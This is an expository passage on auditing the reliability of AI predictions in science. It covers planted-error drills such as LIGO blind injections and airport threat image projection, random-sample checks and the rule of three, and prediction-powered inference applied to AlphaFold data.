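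Blind injections also made people doubt real signals. Riles recalls in *New Territory* that when he read about the 2015 signal, he immediately concluded it was an injection. His colleagues searched dozens of data channels for traces of an injection and even considered the possibility of sabotage by a disgruntled former employee. They could at least ask the injection team, which was not active at the time. If the signal had arrived during a period of blind injections, the team might have had to keep quiet.

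Physicists also disagree about how the possibility of a fake signal affects analysts. Kanner and Weinstein say it gave both enthusiasts and sceptics a reason to question their first reaction. Katsavounidis warns that it may make people less attentive and less willing to search, and suggests limiting drills to a short period fixed in advance. Both effects seem likely, and the LIGO drills could not show which was stronger.

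### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners face the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. They almost never see a real bomb, and they seldom learn whether they have missed something. Threat image projection addresses both problems by inserting pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe the feedback in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. The screener gets a message confirming that she spotted the fake or, if she didn't respond in time, that she missed it. She also gets a message if she raises an alarm when the computer has planted nothing, since she may have found a real threat.

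The system also gives managers a score for each screener, and screeners who score below a monthly standard may have to retrain. Scoring them accurately takes a lot of data. If a screener finds 16 of 20 planted threats in a month, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

The evidence that the system improves detection is encouraging but limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, such as training or equipment, and outsiders cannot easily check because the performance data are classified.

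### Bursts of frequent targets

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare weapons in simulated luggage. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. The researchers interrupted the search with short bursts in which half the images contained a target and people learned after each answer whether they were right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

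In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) suggest that because people received feedback only during the bursts, they used the bursts to judge how common targets were and kept expecting targets afterwards. Feedback on every answer may have the opposite effect, because when targets are rare, people mostly learn that they were right to answer "nothing there". Across 29 publications, people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and this shift was larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer, though the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the difference is real, a laboratory that told its staff each time they had correctly accepted a prediction could make them less likely to report a wrong one.

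The probe-trials study tested whether planted targets need to come in bursts. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 25 of which contained a T. The researchers added 50 extra screens with feedback, either in a single burst or scattered through the task. Both helped the students find more of the original 25 targets, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. In the scattered version, planted targets outnumbered the real ones by two to one, which would be a very high ratio in most workplaces.

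In another experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested this was because the planted letters drew people's eyes towards similar shapes, without making them examine more of the screen.

Planted targets may also do no better than other precautions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases (catch trials) did not improve detection compared with having two people screen the images.

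### What makes a planted error informative

The letter experiments show that planted errors must resemble the real errors people need to find. LIGO's software was designed to detect signals like the Big Dog, so finding it was weak evidence that analysts would notice something unexpected. Structural biologists would have the same problem. They could plant misplaced loops, a known error, but a new prediction system might fail in ways nobody has thought to imitate.

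Checkers must also be unable to tell that an error was planted. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes fake weapons that appear to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle above neatly packed belongings. A screener who learns to spot these signs could get an excellent score and still miss a real gun. LIGO's analysts could have found evidence of the planted signal by opening the forbidden channels, so the test depended on their honesty.

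Someone independent of the checkers needs to keep a complete record of the planted errors, which must be removed before they can enter the literature. LIGO removed the Big Dog from its data before publishing its results, and its public data files flag recorded injections second by second, although LIGO overlooked at least one injection.

Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, ran modern software on LIGO's old data and found what looked like a merger of two neutron stars on 5 June 2007, eight years before the first accepted detection. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate less than once in a billion years. Neither the public list nor LIGO's internal records showed an injection within four hours of it. But the team became suspicious because a burst of noise coincided almost exactly with the supposed merger. They examined the channels that controlled the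 mirrors and found a matching nudge, which showed that the signal was a badly made blind injection that nobody had listed.

Only one detector was running at the time, and the search software of the day needed data from two, so the original analysts could not have found the signal. That may be why nobody recorded it in the written lists. Almost 19 years later, the automatic log showed that the signal was fake. But that log is not public, so researchers with only the public data could not have confirmed this.

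### A thought experiment with predicted structures

Researchers have planted errors in AI output during experiments, as in the 2025 trial that gave physicians in Pakistan flawed advice from ChatGPT. The physicians were working on written cases, so no patient was at risk. It would be harder to plant errors in a scientific database that people use for real work.

Suppose the managers of a database of predicted protein structures want to know whether biologists would notice a wrong structure with a high confidence score. They could not responsibly plant one in the public files. Users would download it, other databases would copy it, and developers might train new systems on it. A later correction would not reach everyone. During the pandemic, a mistake in one experimental structure spread to at least 12 others.

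The managers would instead need a closed group of volunteers who knew that some of the predictions they reviewed would be wrong, but not which. Creating an error by moving a loop by hand could leave strained bonds or overlapping atoms that standard software would flag. It would be better to use real predictions that had high confidence scores but that unpublished experiments had shown to be wrong. Laboratories already lend unpublished structures to CASP, so some might lend them for this too. An outside body could hold the list of planted errors, while the software logged each one.

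The reviewers would also need evidence that could reveal the mistake, such as mutation results or cross-linking data. If only a six-month experiment could reveal it, the most careful laboratory would waste six months discovering what the organisers already knew. The method therefore suits checks that people can do at their desks. The organisers would have to disclose each planted error before anyone ordered compounds or submitted a paper based on it.

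Suppose the volunteers review 10,000 predictions, including 50 planted errors, and catch 35 of them. Their detection rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 81%. If they also find 14 real errors, the organisers could estimate that there were 20 in total (14 / 0.7) and that the volunteers missed six. But if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, and the volunteers catch only 35% of them, there were 40 real errors and the volunteers missed 26. To tell these cases apart, the organisers would have to test a random sample of the predictions the volunteers passed.

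The exercise might also make the volunteers too suspicious. If they wrongly questioned 3% of sound predictions instead of 1%, they would cause about 200 unnecessary investigations. At one day each, these would take one person most of a working year.

Fifty planted errors could measure the volunteers' alertness but would probably be too few to improve it. In the scattered version of the letter experiment, one screen in six was planted. To match that rate, the organisers would need to add about 2,000 wrong structures to 10,000 genuine predictions. Open practice would take less work. Before a review session, the volunteers could judge 50 structures, half of them known to be wrong, and see the answer after each one. This would work much like Wolfe's bursts, without deceiving anyone or leaving fakes to remove afterwards. But those bursts improved searches within a single laboratory task, so the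 organisers would have to find out how often volunteers need to repeat the practice when they review structures for months.

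## Checking a random sample and correcting for the errors found

Researchers have to compare some of a prediction system's real predictions with ground truth to find out how often it is wrong, because planted errors only measure how alert the checkers are. If they choose those predictions at random, they can learn a good deal about millions of predictions from a few hundred checks, and they can use the errors they find to correct conclusions based on the rest. However, measuring how often rare errors occur takes many checks, and a single laboratory seldom has much reason to pay for them.

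### What a clean record shows

A system may still make errors even if a laboratory checks 100 randomly chosen predictions and finds that all of them are right. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, it would pass all 100 checks about 37% of the time. If it were wrong 3% of the time, it would pass them all about 5% of the time. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3%.

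A system with error rate p passes n random checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. If none of 300 patients has a side effect, the rule gives a limit of 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the limit to label a side effect's frequency can make it look more common than it is.

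To show that an error rate is below 0.1%, researchers need about 3,000 checks without an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the exact figure as 2,995. If one check finds an error, they need about 4,700 in total. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would make at least one error in 3,000 checks 78% of the time.

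Determining a protein structure by experiment costs over $100,000, according to Gronsbell in *Prediction-based inference for large-scale scientific inquiry*, so checking 3,000 predictions this way would cost more than $300 million. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of predictions, and 3,000 would be enough for AlphaFold's whole database. But biologists who want the same assurance for each of ten protein families need 3,000 checks in each. They also have to allow for calculating ten limits instead of one. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the ten is too low can be as high as 40%.

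Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, sums up the problem as "better models are harder to audit". This is true if auditors want the sampling error to be small relative to the error rate. With 1,000 checks, the typical sampling error is about 0.9 percentage points when the error rate is 10%, which is about a tenth of the rate, and 0.3 points when the error rate is 1%, which is about a third. But an auditor who only wants to know whether the rate is below 5% will find the better model easier to audit.

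Wang also proves that nobody can guarantee an accurate measurement of calibration without some true answers. A calibrated system and a badly miscalibrated one can produce exactly the same predictions and confidence scores, so only the true answers can distinguish them. A second AI model asked to judge the first may catch many errors, but researchers still need true answers to learn how many it misses.

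### Why the sample has to be random

Laboratories usually check predictions that interest them. They will underestimate the error rate if they mostly study familiar proteins, and overestimate it if they mostly test predictions they doubt. More checks of the same kind do not correct this bias. Suppose 1% of 9,000 predictions for familiar proteins are wrong, as are 20% of 1,000 predictions for other proteins, so that the overall error rate is 2.9%. If laboratories check 1,000 familiar proteins and find ten errors, they will put the rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. A random sample of 200 predictions with six errors would give a wider range, from about 1% to 6%, but that range would include the true rate.

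*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) asks which predictions will get validated when they vastly outnumber the experiments that laboratories can do. Mo proposes, among other things, that people inspect random samples of AI output along with items that software has flagged. This seems sensible, but the inspectors would have to exclude the flagged items from their estimate of the error rate, or give them less weight, because those items are more likely to be wrong.

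*The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (Kang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build random checks into a computer simulation. At each step, a model predicts the forces on a group of atoms, which takes much less computation than calculating them with quantum mechanics. The program first decides whether to accept the prediction, then randomly chooses whether to run the full calculation as well. An accepted prediction stays in use whatever the check shows, although the result can improve later predictions. Because the random choice comes after the decision to accept, the program cannot apply a stricter standard to the steps that will be checked.

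If each accepted step has a 5% chance of being checked, 1,200 steps lead to about 60 checks. If none finds an excessive error, Kang and colleagues can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.84% of the accepted predictions had one. The rule of three gives nearly the same limit, 3/60 or 5%. These checks need only computing time, but they compare the model with another calculation, so, like the DFT checks on GNoME's crystals, they would not reveal an error in that calculation.

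### Correcting an average

Researchers often use predictions to estimate an average, such as the share of proteins that bind a certain drug. They could treat the predictions as facts, but any bias in the predictions would carry over into the answer. They could also ignore the predictions and use only the cases they have checked, but a small sample gives an imprecise answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, combine the two:

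estimate = average of all N predictions + average of (truth − prediction) in n checked cases

The second term measures how far the predictions are too low or too high on average, and adding it removes the bias. If the N predictions and the n checks come from separate random samples, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = Var(prediction) / N + Var(truth − prediction) / n

The square root of the variance is the standard error, which indicates how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth.

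For example, a program predicts whether each of 10,000 proteins binds a drug, and it predicts binding for 30%. A laboratory then tests another 200 proteins chosen at random from the same population and finds that 68 bind the drug. The program had missed 13 of those 68 and had wrongly predicted binding for five others. Each missed protein counts as +1, each false alarm as −1 and each correct prediction as 0, so the average of truth minus prediction is (13 − 5) / 200, or 0.04. Adding this to 0.30 gives a corrected estimate of 0.34.

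The variance of the predictions is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21. The variance of the differences is 18/200 − 0.04², or 0.0884. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.21/10,000 + 0.0884/200, or about 0.00046, and the standard error is about 0.022. The three ways of estimating the share compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.29 to 0.31 |
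| 200 checks alone | 0.34 | 0.034 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Predictions corrected by the checks | 0.34 | 0.022 | 0.30 to 0.38 |

The range from the predictions alone is the narrowest, but it is misleading because it allows for chance and not for the program's bias. Without the predictions, the laboratory would need about 485 checks to match the precision of the corrected estimate. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 checks, so running the program on a million proteins would reduce the standard error only from 0.022 to 0.021.

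The method doesn't require good predictions, but bad ones widen the range, sometimes beyond what the checks alone would give. If half of the proteins bind the drug and the program guesses by tossing a coin, the differences between truth and prediction have twice the variance of the truth. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the predictions by how useful they are. If they are useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the checks.

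The basic idea is older than machine learning. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that survey statisticians already used the same formula for averages, called the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and his co-authors extended the approach to many other quantities, including medians and regression coefficients.

### 316 checks instead of 799

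One of their examples uses AlphaFold. After a cell makes a protein, it often attaches small chemical groups to some of the amino acids, for instance to switch the protein on or off. Biologists suspect that it does this more often in disordered regions, which have no stable shape. *Proteomics with AlphaFold*, a set of workshop notes, explains that these regions are flexible and easy to reach. An earlier team had tested the idea on hundreds of thousands of amino acids, using AlphaFold's structures to predict which ones were in disordered regions.

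That team calculated an odds ratio. If 40% of modified amino acids and 20% of unmodified ones are in disordered regions, the odds are 40 to 60 and 20 to 80, and the odds ratio is about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Prediction errors can distort the ratio if they affect the two groups differently. If the predictions put 50% of the modified amino acids in disordered regions instead of 40%, but were correct for the unmodified ones, the ratio would rise to 4.

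Angelopoulos and colleagues had both the prediction and the right answer for 10,803 amino acids. In each of 100 trials, they randomly chose some as the checked sample and hid the answers for the rest. They corrected the predictions and compared the result with the odds ratio for the full set. The predictions alone overstated the association and gave far too narrow a range. For all three kinds of modification they examined, the corrected range was valid and narrower than the range from the checked sample alone. They needed 316 checked amino acids with the predictions, and 799 without them, to show that the odds ratio was above 1.

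The saving was smaller in some other fields. To show that a gene's typical activity was above a certain level, researchers needed 764 checks instead of 900. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 instead of 449. In every example, the range calculated from the predictions alone missed the true value.

These tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose the checked cases at random from data whose answers they already had, which a laboratory starting from new predictions could not do. Checking 316 amino acids scattered across a large database would also be hard, because the laboratory might have to study almost as many proteins. Checking 316 in one protein would be much easier, but AlphaFold's errors within a protein tend to be correlated, so the results would provide little information about its errors in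 other proteins.

### Checking doubtful predictions more often

Newer versions of the method help researchers decide what to check. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning the size of a study. Other methods let researchers check some kinds of predictions more often than others, as long as every kind has a known chance of being checked. For example, they might check one in ten predictions for unfamiliar proteins and one in a hundred for familiar ones. They would then count each error ten times in the unfamiliar group and a hundred times in the familiar group.

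Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, go further by updating the model after each check and using it to choose the next case. They are more likely to choose cases where the model is unsure, but every case has some chance of being chosen. On most of their datasets, the 95% ranges contained the true average about 95% of the time.

The exception was a set of 142,404 card transactions, of which only 223 were fraudulent. When the researchers checked 2.5% of the transactions, the ranges from three methods that used the model to choose cases contained the true fraud rate 63 to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for purely random checks. The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so those methods were unlikely to check them. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without any of these frauds made the fraud rate look lower and more certain than it was.

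A biologist who mostly checks predicted structures with low confidence scores could miss errors in the high-scoring ones. It would be safer to set aside a fixed part of the budget for random checks of high-scoring predictions, even though most of those checks will find no errors.

Small samples cause problems even when errors are not rare. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested two versions of PPI++ on AlphaFold data after adding noise to the predictions. The version that used the same checked sample for every step gave ranges that missed the true value too often. The version that split the sample gave ranges that covered the true value as reliably as those from the standard method, which ignores the predictions.

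### What the correction leaves uncorrected

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but leaves the individual predictions unchanged. In the drug example, the program misclassified 18 of the 200 proteins, or 9%, so it probably misclassified about 900 of the 10,000. The laboratory knows that about 400 more proteins bind the drug than the program predicted, but it doesn't know which predictions are wrong. A chemist interested in one protein needs a method for individual predictions, such as the isotonic regression that other researchers used to turn ipTM into a probability.

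The correction also fails if the checked cases are unrepresentative. If the 200 proteins had all been familiar ones that the program predicted almost perfectly, the correction would have been close to zero and the estimate would have stayed near 0.30. The range would also have been narrower, making the laboratory more confident in a worse estimate. Song and colleagues say that researchers mostly cannot use their data to test whether the checked cases are representative and have to rely on how they chose them.

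The checked cases must also be absent from the model's training data. Overlap between the two, called data leakage, makes the ranges too narrow, as Song and colleagues show with data on house prices. Anyone correcting AlphaFold's predictions would therefore have to leave out the PDB structures it was trained on.

Researchers can sometimes correct for a known difference between the checked and unchecked cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted plankton in underwater images from 2014 using checked answers from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the particles. Their correction worked because that share was the main difference between the two years. They describe more general forms of distribution shift as an open problem.

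Even a random sample can become unrepresentative if some of the experiments fail. Suppose a laboratory picks 200 predicted structures at random but can solve only 180 of the proteins, and finds nine errors among them. The error rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 4.5%, if the other 20 predictions are all right, to 14.5%, if they are all wrong. Proteins that are hard to solve may also be hard to predict, so the laboratory cannot assume that the missing 20 resemble the rest. This would be a serious problem for a random check of AlphaFold's database, since the Protein Structure Initiative failed to solve most of the proteins it chose.

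### Who pays for the checks

As predictions improve, each laboratory has less reason to check them. Suppose a check takes one day and relying on a wrong prediction wastes 50 days. When 10% of predictions are wrong, a check saves five days on average, so laboratories check everything and the field learns the error rate as a by-product. When 1% are wrong, a check saves only half a day on average, which is less than it takes, so laboratories sensibly stop checking and the field no longer learns the error rate.

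Suppose an update raises the error rate to 5%. Checking every prediction would again be worthwhile, but nobody knows this. Each unchecked prediction wastes 2.5 days on average, while a check would take one day, so the 1,000 laboratories together lose 15,000 days a year by not checking. Checking a random sample of 300 predictions would probably have revealed the change, because the sample would contain about 15 errors instead of three. This would take 300 days, which would be worthwhile for the field as a whole even if there were only a one-in-ten chance that the update had made the predictions worse. But a laboratory that did all 300 checks itself would save only 15 days of its own time a year.

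Checking a random sample is something like what economists call a public good, because everyone can use the result whether or not they helped pay for it. Mohnen and Gans made a similar argument about experimental structures from unfamiliar protein families. Researchers might eventually notice the higher error rate through the wasted work it caused, but only if laboratories traced their failures to the predictions and reported them.

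The checks also have to be repeated because, as Wang points out, any measurement of calibration goes out of date as the system or its uses change. If users can tolerate a drift of two percentage points and the calibration drifts by half a point a year, a measurement stays usable for about four years, though a new version of the system could make it obsolete immediately.

In medicine, regulators can make companies pay for trials before they sell a drug. Developers of scientific prediction systems generally don't face this requirement, although many test their own models. CASP is the closest thing structural biologists have to a shared check. Its targets are difficult and donated, not randomly sampled, so its results don't give an error rate for ordinary predictions. CASP has also struggled to keep its funders, and the $800,000 grant it lost would have paid for fewer than eight new structures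 at Gronsbell's price.
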